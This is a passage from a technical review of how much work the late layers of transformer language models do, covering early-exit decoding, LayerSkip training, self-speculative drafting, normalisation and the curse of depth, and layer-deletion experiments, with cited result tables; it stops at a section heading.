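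Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, found something similar in language models, using prompts with misleading examples like those in the tuned-lens experiments. Each prompt gave some labelled items, such as sentences marked positive or negative, and then a new item to classify. The table shows the average accuracy of the full and truncated models over 14 datasets, with example labels that were all correct or all wrong:

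| Model | Layers kept | Correct examples, full model | Correct examples, truncated | Wrong examples, full model | Wrong examples, truncated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 30 of 48 | 54.2% | 53.7% | 42.0% | 44.6% |
| GPT-J | 16 of 28 | 65.5% | 64.0% | 37.4% | 47.7% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32 of 44 | 61.7% | 62.2% | 45.2% | 46.1% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so only GPT-J's improvement with wrong examples is clearly more than noise. The results with correct examples matter more for the truncation claim, because GPT-J classified text about as well without 12 of its 28 layers, even with no further training.

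The test is even more lenient than ordinary multiple choice. It compares only the possible labels, and it adjusts each label's probability for its typical value across the dataset. The adjustment removes the kind of constant error that the tuned lens corrects with its vector $b_l$.

Late attention caused most of the overthinking. Zeroing only the attention in GPT-J's late layers raised accuracy on the misleading prompts to 47.6%, while zeroing only the late MLPs left it at 38.0%. Some late attention heads attend to similar earlier examples and copy their labels. Removing five of these heads, about 1% of the total, closed 39% of the gap between correct and misleading prompts. Copying wrong labels leads to misclassification, but it's a reasonable way to predict how the text will continue.

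### How many layers can newer models skip?

Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, argue that early exit has become less useful as models have improved. They compared models from the Llama, Qwen and Mamba families and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, using 100 prompts each from GSM8K, MMLU, the programming test HumanEval, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

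Three measures compared each layer with the final one: the cosine similarity between their states, the cosine similarity between the readout's scores for every token before conversion to probabilities, and the overlap between their ten top-ranked tokens. Similarity was low in the early layers of most models. It rose earlier and more smoothly in Llama2-7B than in Llama3-8B or the Qwen models, where it rose sharply only near the end.

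They then tested an oracle that exits at the first layer whose token scores have a cosine similarity of at least $\delta$ with the final layer's. For each model and dataset, they chose $\delta$ to skip as many layers as possible while losing no more than five percentage points of accuracy:

| Model | GSM8K accuracy, full model | GSM8K accuracy, early exit | Layers skipped on GSM8K | Layers skipped on MMLU |
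|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 21% | 17% | 2.13% | 4.69% |
| Llama3-8B | 37% | 33% | 0.04% | 0.18% |
| Llama4-Scout | 85% | 82% | 0.18% | 0.32% |
| Qwen2-7B | 53% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54% | 51% | 0.62% | 0.10% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 61% | 57% | 4.48% | 7.26% |

On GSM8K, Llama2-7B skipped about two thirds of a layer per token, and Llama3-8B skipped about one layer every 78 tokens. Llama2-7B also lost about a fifth of its right answers. But with 100 prompts, a loss of four percentage points is only four questions, so the best thresholds are uncertain.

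Wei and colleagues also gave 19 models an early-exit adaptability score, which rewards layers that are both early and similar to the final one. For layer $l$ of $L$, they compute

$$A_l = \tilde{S}_l^{\,\alpha}\left(\frac{L-l}{L}\right)^{1-\alpha}$$

where $\tilde{S}_l$ is the similarity rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two factors. The model's score is the average of $A_l$ over all layers except the last.

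The downward trend is not consistent across model families. The score fell from 0.52 for Llama2-7B to 0.46 for Llama3-8B, but rose from 0.36 for Qwen2-7B to 0.51 for Qwen3-8B. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the newest models, had the highest score at 0.59.

The score is also hard to interpret. If $\alpha$ is one half and the rescaling is $(1+S_l)/2$, a 32-layer model whose intermediate token scores had no similarity to the final ones would still get 0.47, and one with perfect similarity at every layer would get only 0.67. By this measure, Llama3-8B is no better suited to early exit than the model with no similarity.

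Other factors also seemed to matter. Larger models usually scored higher. Wei and colleagues tested one model of each of three types, and found more potential for early exit in the ordinary transformer than in Mamba or the mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP weights for each token. But GPT-OSS-20B is also a mixture-of-experts model, so type alone can't determine this potential. As Pythia 12B trained, its middle layers became less similar to its final layer. Training Qwen3-4B to follow instructions had a similar effect.

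### Is the similarity threshold a true upper bound?

Wei and colleagues' oracle may underestimate the most that conventional early exit could save, although they describe it as showing that maximum. Cosine similarity between token scores can be low even when the predictions are identical. Suppose the final layer gives three tokens scores of $(2, 0, -2)$ and an earlier layer gives them $(4, 2, 0)$. The probabilities are the same, because adding 2 to every score doesn't affect them. But the cosine similarity is only 0.63, so a threshold of 0.9 would prevent the model from exiting at the earlier layer even though the predictions there are the same.

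The opposite error is also possible. Scores of $(5, 4.9, 0)$ and $(4.9, 5, 0)$ have a cosine similarity above 0.999 but different top tokens, so the oracle would exit and output the wrong token.

A better oracle would exit at the first layer whose top token matches the final layer's, as in CALM. Wei and colleagues ran every layer for every token in their test, so no keys or values were missing. This rule would therefore reproduce the full model's output exactly, and no rule that does so could exit earlier. The true upper bound is at least as high as the figures in the table, and possibly much higher.

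*LayerSkip* (Elhoushi, Shrivastava et al., 2024) applied this rule to a Llama 1 7B model completing one Python function. The average token needed 23.45 of the 32 layers, which would save about a quarter of the computation. But some tokens that looked easy needed every layer, including the "for" at the start of a loop. The model predicted "range" at layer 7, switched to another token between layers 22 and 26, and then returned to "range". To stop at layer 7, a real exit rule would need a signal there that the first guess would turn out to be right. *River-LLM* used the same definition with Llama 3.2 1B on GSM8K and concluded that exiting separately for each token had great potential.

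The actual savings depend on how well an exit rule recognises tokens that no longer need the late layers, so *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025) recommends measuring speed with realistic confidence rules.

Reported exit rates can be misleading too. In *TIDE*, Jaber and Jaber (2026) trained small classifiers to decide when each token could exit, without changing the model. When DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B read a prompt, they counted 100% of tokens as exiting, but only 5% exited at layer 11. The rest exited at layer 31, the last or second-to-last layer of the 32-layer network. Tokens generated per second rose by 6.6%.

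The agreement between early and final layers is often poor. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports that when Mistral 7B was truncated at block 15 and kept its original readout, it picked the same top token as the full model only 5.5% of the time, and 19.6% when truncated at block 23. Training a separate readout at each exit for 500 steps raised these figures to 30.2% and 40.4%, so some of the failure came from the format of the state. With longer training on three models, agreement reached 35% to 53%, which is still far too low for an early exit to reliably replace the full model.

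Kaplan got much higher exit rates by setting the threshold separately for each kind of text. He attached a trained affine map to layer 14 of the 28-layer Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and left the model's weights unchanged. For each kind of text, he chose the lowest threshold at which 90% of the tokens that exited early were acceptable. A token was acceptable if it was in the smallest set of the full model's most likely tokens that covered 90% of the probability. With these thresholds, 96% of tokens could exit at layer 14 in arithmetic problems, 29% in Python and 8% in explanations in Chinese.

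But this standard doesn't ensure right answers. Three models each solved all 60 arithmetic problems when run in full, but between 10 and 28 with early exit, in the setting that best preserved their token choices. Most of the text in a worked solution is easy to predict, so the average can stay high even when the model gets a few crucial digits wrong.

Another approach skips different layers for different questions without stopping early. *Dr.LLM* (2025) describes a search for layer sequences that skip some layers or run some twice. The sequences that preserved or improved accuracy saved an average of 1.82 layers. This also suggests that the figures in Wei and colleagues' table are too low as a general limit on skipping layers, but the search kept only sequences that had already succeeded, and those sequences could include the late layers.

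### Training a network to tolerate missing layers

Researchers can also train a network to need fewer layers. The oldest method is stochastic depth, or layer dropout, which randomly skips layers during training:

$$h_l = h_{l-1} + m_l\,g_l(h_{l-1}), \qquad m_l = \begin{cases}0 & \text{with probability } p_l\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

*Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth* (2016) introduced the method to make very deep image networks easier to train. Networks trained this way could grow well beyond 1,000 layers and still improve on test images. All the layers run when the network is in use. *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout* (2019) applied a version called LayerDrop to transformers so that users could remove layers after training.

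Random skipping doesn't directly prepare a network for truncation, because some late layers usually remain, as they did when Veit and colleagues deleted random modules.

LayerSkip therefore combines layer dropout with a loss at the intermediate layers. With the layers numbered from 1, the dropout probability is

$$p_l = p_{\max}\left(2^{(l-1)/(L-1)} - 1\right)$$

so the first layer always runs and the last has the highest chance of being skipped. When training starts from scratch, the probabilities also rise over the course of training. For Llama 2 7B, $p_{\max}$ was 0.1. An average pass then skips only 1.4 of the 32 layers, and the chance that it skips all of the last 16 is less than one in $10^{18}$. Dropout at this rate makes the network less dependent on particular late layers, but it practically never shows the readout what a model truncated at half depth would produce.

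The second part of the method, the exit loss, does:

$$\mathcal{J} = \sum_{l=1}^{L}\tilde{e}_l\,\mathcal{L}(h_l), \qquad \sum_{l=1}^{L}\tilde{e}_l = 1$$

The weights $\tilde{e}_l$ grow roughly with the square of the depth. For Llama 2 7B, the formula gives the final layer about five times the weight of layer 16. All the layers share the original readout. Including every layer's loss at every step slowed training and made the final layer less accurate, so Elhoushi and colleagues included only some at each step. For Llama 2 7B, they included every eighth layer at each step, rotating which ones.

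They trained existing Llama 2 models this way on 52 billion tokens, and Llama 3 8B on 419 billion. The table compares these models with the originals. The half-depth results come from removing the second half of each model's layers. In NaturalQuestions, the model has to write short answers.

| Model and test | Original, full depth | LayerSkip, full depth | Original, half depth | LayerSkip, half depth |
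|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Wikipedia perplexity | 4.32 | 4.30 | 1,900 | 8.12 |
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | 46.0% | 43.1% | 38.9% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, NaturalQuestions | 25.1% | 23.2% | 0.06% | 4.07% |
| Llama 2 13B, Wikipedia perplexity | 3.97 | 3.98 | 507 | 10.5 |
| Llama 2 13B, MMLU | 55.2% | 53.7% | 49.2% | 52.9% |
| Llama 2 13B, NaturalQuestions | 31.5% | 31.8% | 0.61% | 4.43% |
| Llama 3 8B, Wikipedia perplexity | 5.63 | 5.38 | 110,000 | 12.2 |
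| Llama 3 8B, MMLU | 66.5% | 60.5% | 27.6% | 38.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, NaturalQuestions | 30.3% | 27.5% | 0% | 4.63% |

The results for the original models at half depth contradict the truncation claim. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a perplexity of 110,000 is only slightly better than guessing at random. At half depth, Llama 2 13B was useless for predicting text and writing answers, but even under this strict truncation it kept most of its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

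LayerSkip made the half-depth models far better at predicting text, but they remained much worse than the full models, especially at writing answers. The training also reduced Llama 3 8B's full-depth accuracy on MMLU by six percentage points. Half the layers worked better on a narrow task. A 24-layer model finetuned with LayerSkip to turn requests into structured commands gave exactly the right output 77% of the time at layer 12, while the model trained without LayerSkip got none right with layers removed.

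### Drafting with the early layers

Self-speculative decoding uses the early layers for speed but lets the full model make the final choice. It works in rounds:

1. The first $E$ layers and the readout generate $d$ draft tokens, one after another.
2. The remaining layers process all the draft tokens together, which takes much less time than processing them one by one.
3. The model keeps the draft tokens up to the first one that differs from the full model's choice. It then adds the full model's own next token and starts a new round.

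If the full model always picks its top token, drafting does not change the output. LayerSkip also saves computation by reusing the keys and values that the first $E$ layers computed for the drafts.

The speed depends on how often the early layers guess correctly. Suppose that each draft token matches the full model with probability $a$, independently of the others. The expected number of new tokens per round is

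$$1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^d = \frac{1-a^{d+1}}{1-a}$$

If a 32-layer model drafts four tokens with its first eight layers, and checking several tokens takes as long as processing one, each round takes the time of $4 \times 8 + 32 = 64$ layers. If $a = 0.8$, the round yields 3.36 tokens on average, which would normally take the time of 108 layers, so generation is 1.7 times faster. If $a = 0.5$, the round yields 1.94 tokens on average, and generation is slightly slower than normal.

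Elhoushi and colleagues measured speedups of 1.34 to 2.16 times with LayerSkip models. The early layers must have predicted many tokens correctly, but the late layers still checked these predictions and corrected mistakes. The early layers could therefore give very poor answers on their own even when the speedup is good.

Ordinary models can also draft for themselves, usually by skipping selected layers instead of stopping early. *Component-Aware Self-Speculative Decoding in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) cites speedups of 1.3 to 1.7 times for CLaSp and 1.3 to 1.6 times for SWIFT, two such methods that need no extra training. *KnapSpec* (2026) contrasts them with Kangaroo, which stops early but trains an adapter to connect the early layers to the full model.

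*SpecBound* (2026) tries to make the drafts more reliable by limiting how far the early layers can draft before the full model checks their output. *Cannot Wait to Verify* (2026) warns that simple confidence rules can fail on ambiguous or unfamiliar inputs. The full model then rejects more drafts, and the extra rounds of drafting and checking cancel some of the savings.

*Don't Drop Dropout* (Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues, 2026), the closest successor to LayerSkip, uses dropout alone, with no exit loss. Its more than 2,400 models, the largest with 8.2 billion parameters, got worse only gradually as they lost layers. A higher average dropout rate in training predicted better tolerance of early exit. The reported speedups reach 1.5 times with negligible loss of accuracy.

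They recommend dropout rates that rise with depth, as in LayerSkip, but fall during training, whereas LayerSkip raises them when training from scratch. In a preliminary comparison, a 10% dropout rate raised validation loss by about 3% in two small models. Dropout with better settings matched or improved on ordinary training while saving up to 25% of the training computation.

### How much comes from the architecture, and how much from training?

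Training with LayerSkip lowered the perplexity of the first half of Llama 2 7B from 1,900 to 8.12 without adding or removing any parts of the network, so a residual architecture can support early exit but doesn't guarantee it. The models in that comparison had also seen different amounts of text, but among models trained from scratch on the same 26 billion tokens, those trained with LayerSkip were still more accurate at early layers.

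*Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (2026) isolates the effect of the training objective more precisely. A looped model runs the same group of layers several times. One version learned to predict the next token after every pass, while the other learned to predict it only from a mixture of the states from all the passes. With the same exit rule, the first version beat a baseline trained at random depths, and did so at every model size. The second had never learned to predict after only two passes, and when it stopped there, it was about 0.27 bits per byte of text worse than the baseline at 140 million parameters.

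A model trained to stop at several depths can still fail when stopped at a depth that training didn't cover. *Telescopic Language Models* (2026) examined a design with a separate readout for each trained exit. When the model stopped between those exits, its predictions collapsed, mostly because no readout had been trained on the state there.

More training with the ordinary objective may even make early exit harder. The middle layers of Pythia 12B became less like the final layer during training, and the first half of Llama 3 8B predicted text much worse than the first half of Llama 2 7B. *LayerSkip* suggests that Llama 3 did worse because it was trained on more tokens, and a separate experiment in the paper supports this.

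Skip connections aren't necessary for early exit either. Kaya and colleagues compared a ResNet-56 with VGG-16, which has no skip connections. They froze the networks' weights, trained only the internal classifiers, and limited each network's average computation to half the usual amount. On CIFAR-10, VGG-16's accuracy fell from 93.1% to 92.8%, while the ResNet's fell from 91.9% to 84.5%. Training the ResNet together with its internal classifiers raised its accuracy to 91.4% with the same amount of computation. VGG-16 is a much larger network, so the comparison doesn't show that skip connections make early exit harder. Skip connections do keep the state the same size from layer to layer, at least within a stage, so one readout can work at many depths with suitable training.

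## Why do late layers change the residual stream so little, and what do they add?

In most large language models, a typical late layer turns the residual stream by only a small angle, so pruning methods that rank layers by angular distance or block influence tend to delete late layers. But the residual stream is a sum that grows with depth, so late layers turn it only slightly even when every layer adds a vector of the same size.

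### Why later writes turn the stream less

Pre-normalisation (Pre-LN), which *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) describes as the default in most language models, normalises each layer's input but not the stream itself. Each layer's input is therefore the same size, however large the stream is. At the start of training, the layers' weights are also similar in size, so each layer adds a similar amount to the stream, while the stream grows with each addition.

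Suppose that every write has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others, and count the embedding as the first write. The sum of the first $l-1$ writes then has length $\sqrt{l-1}$, and the next write turns it by

$$\theta_l = \arctan\frac{1}{\sqrt{l-1}}$$

The second write turns the sum by 45 degrees, the tenth by about 18 and the hundredth by about 6. Block influence falls from 0.05 at the tenth write to 0.005 at the hundredth.

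Yet all hundred writes contribute equally to the final sum. Removing any one of them alone turns the final sum by the same 6 degrees. Each of the last fifty writes turns the running sum by at most about 8 degrees, but removing all fifty leaves a state 45 degrees away from the full one.

Real writes differ from this example in both direction and length. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) found that adjacent layers systematically counteract each other's writes in five of seven major open models, so two large writes can leave the stream almost unchanged. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) found that MLP outputs were largest in the final layers across 16 models, which partly offsets the effect of the stream's growth.

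### The curse of depth

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, argue that this growth stops late layers from learning much. Their argument starts from the derivative of a layer's output with respect to its input:

$$\frac{\partial h_l}{\partial h_{l-1}} = I + \frac{\partial g_l}{\partial\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_{l-1})}\cdot\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_{l-1})}{\partial h_{l-1}}$$

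Normalisation divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the stream's coordinates, so the last factor shrinks as $1/\sigma$. When $\sigma$ is large, the derivative is close to the identity matrix $I$. Sun and colleagues plotted these derivatives for Llama-2-7B and found that they approached the identity in deeper layers. They conclude that these layers barely transform the stream.

But a layer can change the prediction even if its derivative is close to the identity. A layer that adds the same vector to every state has a derivative of exactly $I$, and that vector can change the prediction. The derivative also describes only the effect of small changes to the state. In a long stream, the states for two different texts can be far apart, so a layer may add quite different vectors to them even if it responds weakly to small changes.

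The abstract also states that the variance $\sigma^2$ grows exponentially with depth, but the paper's lemma only shows that the growth is between linear and exponential. Writes of fixed size can't produce exponential growth, because even if $l$ writes of length 1 all pointed the same way, their sum would have length $l$ and the variance would grow as $l^2$. Exponential growth requires writes that get longer as the stream does, and such writes could change its direction as much as the early ones did.

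The growth in variance is well supported. In a 12-layer model with 130 million parameters, the variance in the last layer rose to about 175 over 10,000 training steps. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) varied only the number of layers, from 12 to 32, and found that deeper models had higher variance in the last layer and layers that were less useful on average.

### Changing the normalisation

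Sun and colleagues propose LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalised input of layer $l$ by $1/\sqrt{l}$. It kept the variance of the 12-layer model below about 25 and lowered its perplexity from 26.73 to 25.76. In a model with a billion parameters, perplexity fell from 17.02 to 15.71. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, the loss fell from 2.69 to 2.50. Deleting late layers from the 12-layer model did more harm with the scaling than without it, which suggests that those layers had become more useful.

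The scaling initially weakens late layers, so it is odd that it should work by strengthening them. If shrinking a layer's input shrinks its write by the same factor, the hundredth write in the example above turns the sum by only 2.5 degrees instead of 5.7. Any gain in the late layers' usefulness therefore has to come from what they learn during training.

*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that, by its measures, models with LayerNorm Scaling made no more use of their depth than ordinary ones, and changes to their later layers had smaller effects downstream. It concludes that the scaling concentrates computation in earlier layers. LayerNorm Scaling may well lower perplexity, but better use of late layers might not be the reason.

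Post-LN, the older alternative to pre-normalisation, provides stronger evidence that pre-normalisation matters. It normalises the stream after each addition, so in the example with writes of length 1, the stream would return to length 1 after every layer. Each new write would turn the stream by 45 degrees and halve every earlier write's share of the stream's squared length. After ten more layers, an early write would have about a thousandth of its original share.

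In a Post-LN model, the early layers should then be the easy ones to remove, and Sun and colleagues found this in BERT-Large. They also trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in normalisation, and found that late layers mattered more with Post-LN and early layers with Pre-LN. *Mix-LN* (2024) had reported the same reversal and a likely cause. At the start of training, gradients were weak in the early layers of the Post-LN model and the late layers of the Pre-LN model.

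The comparison is hard to extend to larger models because Post-LN often fails to train. In Sun and colleagues' tests at 250 million parameters, Post-LN had a perplexity of about 1,410, against 21.92 for Pre-LN. Their tests on larger Pre-LN models, such as Qwen3-8B, measured only MMLU accuracy after deleting single layers. Qwen3-8B loses much more when it has to write its answers.

### Deleting and swapping layers

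Lad and colleagues deleted each layer in turn from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. In separate tests, they swapped each pair of neighbouring layers, for example running layers 1-2-3-4-5 in the order 1-2-4-3-5. Without finetuning, they compared the changed models with the originals on a million tokens of text. The changed models kept 72–95% of their original top-1 accuracy, measured as how often their top token matched the intact model's. This range applies only to the robust part of the network, since changing the first layer was catastrophic in every model.

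Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. A partial explanation is that the stream's direction changes slowly from layer to layer. After a swap, each layer reads a state only slightly different from its usual one, so it writes nearly the same vector, and the order in which the two vectors are added doesn't affect their sum.

Without the first layer, the models spread their predictions over many tokens instead of repeating a single one. Lad and colleagues see this layer as an extension of the embedding that converts the embedding into the form the rest of the network uses. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, but GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. Tests on HellaSwag and two other benchmarks also included Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models. They showed the same general pattern, with models sensitive to changes at either end of the network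 but robust to changes in the middle.

Agreement of 72–95% is high for a damaged network, but it also means that a single layer determined the top token at 5–28% of positions, which is a lot for a layer thought to do very little.

### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues propose that the layers work in four overlapping stages. The first, detokenization, joins pieces of words and names into units. Attention falls mostly on nearby tokens in early layers, and it becomes less local with depth. One attention head in an early layer of Pythia 2.8B carries information from the earlier pieces of a word, such as "refurbishments", to its last piece.

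In the second stage, feature engineering, the model computes what words mean in context. Lad and colleagues trained linear probes to detect whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "bank" in a sentence about a river and one about a robbery. Accuracy peaked around the middle layers and then declined. The logit lens still gave very uncertain predictions at the middle layers, so the information was present before the readout could use it. However, the probes were weak, and even the best got only about 60–65% right on a question with two possible answers.

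During the third stage, prediction ensembling, the model turns this information into candidates for the next token. From about the middle of the network, logit-lens predictions became more certain and closer to the model's final predictions. "Prediction neurons", MLP neurons that raise the scores of particular tokens, appeared at about the same depth and were most common roughly 85% of the way through the network. To test whether these neurons work together, Lad and colleagues trained probes on GPT-2 XL to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes that combined several neurons did better than those that used one, and sometimes better than the model's own top token.

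The last stage is residual sharpening, which removes features no longer needed for the prediction. Suppression neurons, which lower the scores of particular tokens, outnumbered prediction neurons in the last few layers. Lad and colleagues also ran blocks of five layers twice. Repeating blocks in the second half of the network made the final predictions more certain, and repeating those 80–90% of the way through improved some benchmark scores.

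The evidence for the stages is uneven. The deletion and repetition experiments change the model, but most of the other results only show which effects appear at the same depth. The method for finding prediction and suppression neurons multiplies their output weights by the output matrix, so it can only find neurons that write in the format that matrix reads. An early neuron might support a token just as much through later layers and not be counted. The preprint calls the stages a framework for understanding inference. *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2025), the conference version, calls them a hypothesis in its abstract, and that seems the better word.

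### How a small turn changes a prediction

The readout normalises the stream before scoring the tokens, so only its direction affects the scores. In a model whose stream has 4,096 coordinates, normalisation typically gives the state a length of $\sqrt{4096} = 64$. A turn of 5.7 degrees then moves the normalised state by about 6.4. Suppose the output vectors of two tokens differ by a vector of length 1. If the state moves along that difference, the gap between their scores changes by 6.4, which changes the odds between them by a factor of about 600. If only a tenth of the movement lies along the difference, the odds still nearly double.

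This is enough to reorder the top tokens when the leading candidates are close. It can also correct an answer when the late layers do the last step of a calculation, as in the arithmetic prompt where 49 ranked first in the J-lens only in the final layers.

Late layers can sharpen a prediction without adding evidence for it. Suppose half of the stream's squared length lies in directions that don't affect any token's score. If late layers erase that half, normalisation scales up the rest, and every score grows by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. Scores of $(2, 1, 0)$ become about $(2.8, 1.4, 0)$, and the probability of the top token rises from 67% to 77%. The top token stays the same, so accuracy on a multiple-choice test wouldn't change, but the loss would improve if that token is correct.

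The final layer often changes the stream's direction more than its neighbours do, and no later layer can make up for its absence. It is probably less constrained than the others, since its output only has to suit the readout, while every earlier layer's output has to be usable by further layers. This would explain why deleting several layers below the final one is usually safer than deleting the final one. The GPT-2 models that tolerated swapping their last two layers show that the final layer isn't equally specialised in every model.

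### From the current token to the next one

The skip connections carry the current token's embedding through the whole network, so what the layers add has to outweigh or cancel it before the readout can predict the next token. Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, looked for the depth where this happens. They applied the logit lens to Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer model that uses the same matrix for embedding and readout, on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. At each layer, they counted how often the lens's top five tokens included the current token and how often they included the actual next token.

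The next token overtook the current one in the lens output at around layer 17, about two thirds of the way through the model. In one passage, the lens at the word "musical" gave "musical" up to layer 20 and "instrument" from layer 21 on. The actual next word was "chord", so "instrument" was wrong but plausible. At other words, the lens gave fragments of computer code in the middle layers. The shift from current to next token was gradual and came at different depths for different tokens. Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B showed a similar shift at other depths.

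For truncation, the late layers of Gemma are therefore doing something basic. Cut off at layer 20, the model would have written "musical" twice.

Lys and colleagues suggest that the lingering embedding interferes with the prediction. They trained 12-layer models with about 150 million parameters and weakened the skip connection at one layer by a factor $\alpha$:

$$h_l = \alpha h_{l-1} + g_l(h_{l-1})$$

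Removing it completely made training worse. Weakening it at the first layer lowered the loss, and when the location was learned, training weakened it at the last layer. The learned version scored 0.3 to 0.8 points higher than the ordinary model on four text datasets. These gains are small, and interference may not be the cause, because a smaller $\alpha$ also shrinks the stream relative to the layer's output. That would help if the output were too small to have enough effect.

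### Do larger models or harder problems use more depth?

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, tried to measure how many layers do substantial work. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, versions that follow instructions, and versions finetuned to write long reasoning in the style of DeepSeek-R1. They defined the end of the effective depth in three ways:

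- the layer where writes stop pointing against the stream on average and start to reinforce it
- the layer where the KL divergence between the logit lens and the final prediction falls below half its maximum
- the layer where the lens and the final prediction first share more than 30% of their top five tokens

The table gives the results for the instruction-following models on GSM8K, as a share of all layers.

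| Parameters | Layers | Writes reinforce the stream | KL divergence halved | Top-five overlap above 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 75% | 82% | 86% |
| 7 billion | 28 | 75% | 93% | 96% |
| 14 billion | 48 | 69% | 88% | 96% |
| 32 billion | 64 | 73% | 92% | 95% |

By the first measure, the share was roughly constant across model sizes, so the larger models had more layers in both parts of the network. The share was also similar in the models trained for long reasoning. Hu and colleagues infer that these models reason better because they write more tokens, not because they compute more deeply for each one. The share did not rise consistently from HellaSwag to GSM8K to the AIME24 competition problems. But these are averages, so a few tokens could still need more depth.

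They conclude that the models underuse their depth, which depends on treating reinforcement as ineffective. But reinforcing some directions more than others can sharpen or reorder a prediction. The lens measures are also evidence against the conclusion. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the lens shared less than a third of its top five tokens with the final prediction until 95% of the layers had run. A truncated version would therefore need almost all the layers to make even roughly correct predictions.

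Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. For one small reasoning model on GSM8K, the effective depth was 7% by the KL measure and 86% by the overlap measure. They also found that skipping a layer in the second half affected later computation much less than skipping one in the first half. This fits the finding by Csordás and colleagues that late layers matter for the current token but little for future ones.

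### Undertrained or necessary?

These results could mean that late layers are wasted capacity that better training could put to use. Some of the best support comes from Chen and Wei (2026). In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, they combined Post-LN with a different kind of skip connection and got better results than Pre-LN at every depth they compared, from 64 to 1,024 layers. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* found that models that gained layers during training used their later layers more than models trained at full depth from the start. Both results would be unlikely if ordinary training already got all it could from depth.

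The other reading is that late layers make small but necessary adjustments. The shift towards the next token supports this, as do the number of top tokens that change when one layer is missing and the effect of adding layers. *LayerRoPE* (2026) trained several designs at depths of up to 512 layers, and ordinary Pre-LN models kept improving up to 256. If the extra layers were idle, the loss should have levelled off much sooner. The loss did rise again at 512 layers, so very deep networks do have a problem. LayerNorm Scaling didn't solve it, since models that used it got worse beyond 96 layers.

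The two readings are compatible, and both are probably partly right. A late layer may do less than it could have learned to do, while the model still depends on what it does. Only that dependence matters for truncation. Even if a different training method would have made the late layers more useful, that doesn't make the early layers of the existing model any more complete.

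## Do late layers depend mainly on some of the earlier layers?

The subset claim is about what the late layers use when they are present, so it is separate from the truncation claim, which is about what the network can do without them. Every layer of a transformer reads the whole residual stream, so layer 60 could use anything that layers 1 to 59 wrote. In practice it may use only part of this, but there are several ways to divide the stream into parts, and they give different answers.

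### Three versions of the claim

The statement that late layers depend mainly on some of the earlier layers could mean any of these:

- *Few layers*: a late layer needs the writes of only a few whole layers, such as 5, 12 and 31.
- *Few components*: a late layer needs only a small share of the individual neurons and attention outputs below it, but these may be spread over every earlier layer.
- *Late independence*: late layers need what the first half of the network wrote, but hardly need each other's writes.

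The few-layers version is the original subset claim, and the other two are easy to mistake for it. In an 80-layer network with perfect late independence, layer 70 could still depend on all of the first 40 layers, which is not a small subset. Conversely, if every layer depended only on what the layer just below it added to the residual stream, the few-layers version would be true and late independence would be false.

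### Skipping one layer at a time

Csordás and colleagues ran a prompt through a model and recorded the write of every layer. They then ran the same prompt without layer $s$ and recorded the writes again. If $\tilde h$ is the stream in the second run, the relative change in the write of a later layer $m$ is

$$e_{s\to m} = \frac{\lVert g_m(h_{m-1}) - g_m(\tilde h_{m-1})\rVert}{\lVert g_m(h_{m-1})\rVert}$$

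A value of 0 means that layer $m$ wrote the same vector without layer $s$, and a value of 1 means that the change was as long as the original vector. The main tests used Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and ten GSM8K problems. For each pair of layers, Csordás and colleagues kept the largest value over all tokens and prompts, because a late layer might be needed only rarely, when a problem requires a deep computation.

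Layers in the second half had little effect on what later layers added to the residual stream, although they affected the output about as much as early layers did. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the late layers work on the current prediction mostly independently of each other.

A variant of the test skipped layer $s$ only up to some position in the text and measured changes only after that position, so any effect had to travel through attention. Layers in the second half then had almost no influence on what later layers wrote, except for a few at the very top. This means the model makes little use of what most late layers compute for one token when it processes the tokens that follow.

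The smallest and largest Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 405 billion parameters, gave similar results. The effect was weaker in the Qwen 3 models. Qwen 3 32B also differed in that its early layers hardly built on each other's results from earlier tokens. Information from different tokens came together only at around layer 40, where a single layer seemed to collect most of what the layers before it had written. That layer is an exception to the idea that late layers depend mainly on a few earlier ones.

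The pattern also appears in language models trained on protein sequences. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) applied the same test to these models and reports that skipping late layers usually had only a minor effect on the remaining layers. But in models that don't generate their output in order, some of the earliest layers also had little effect.

### What the largest value can hide

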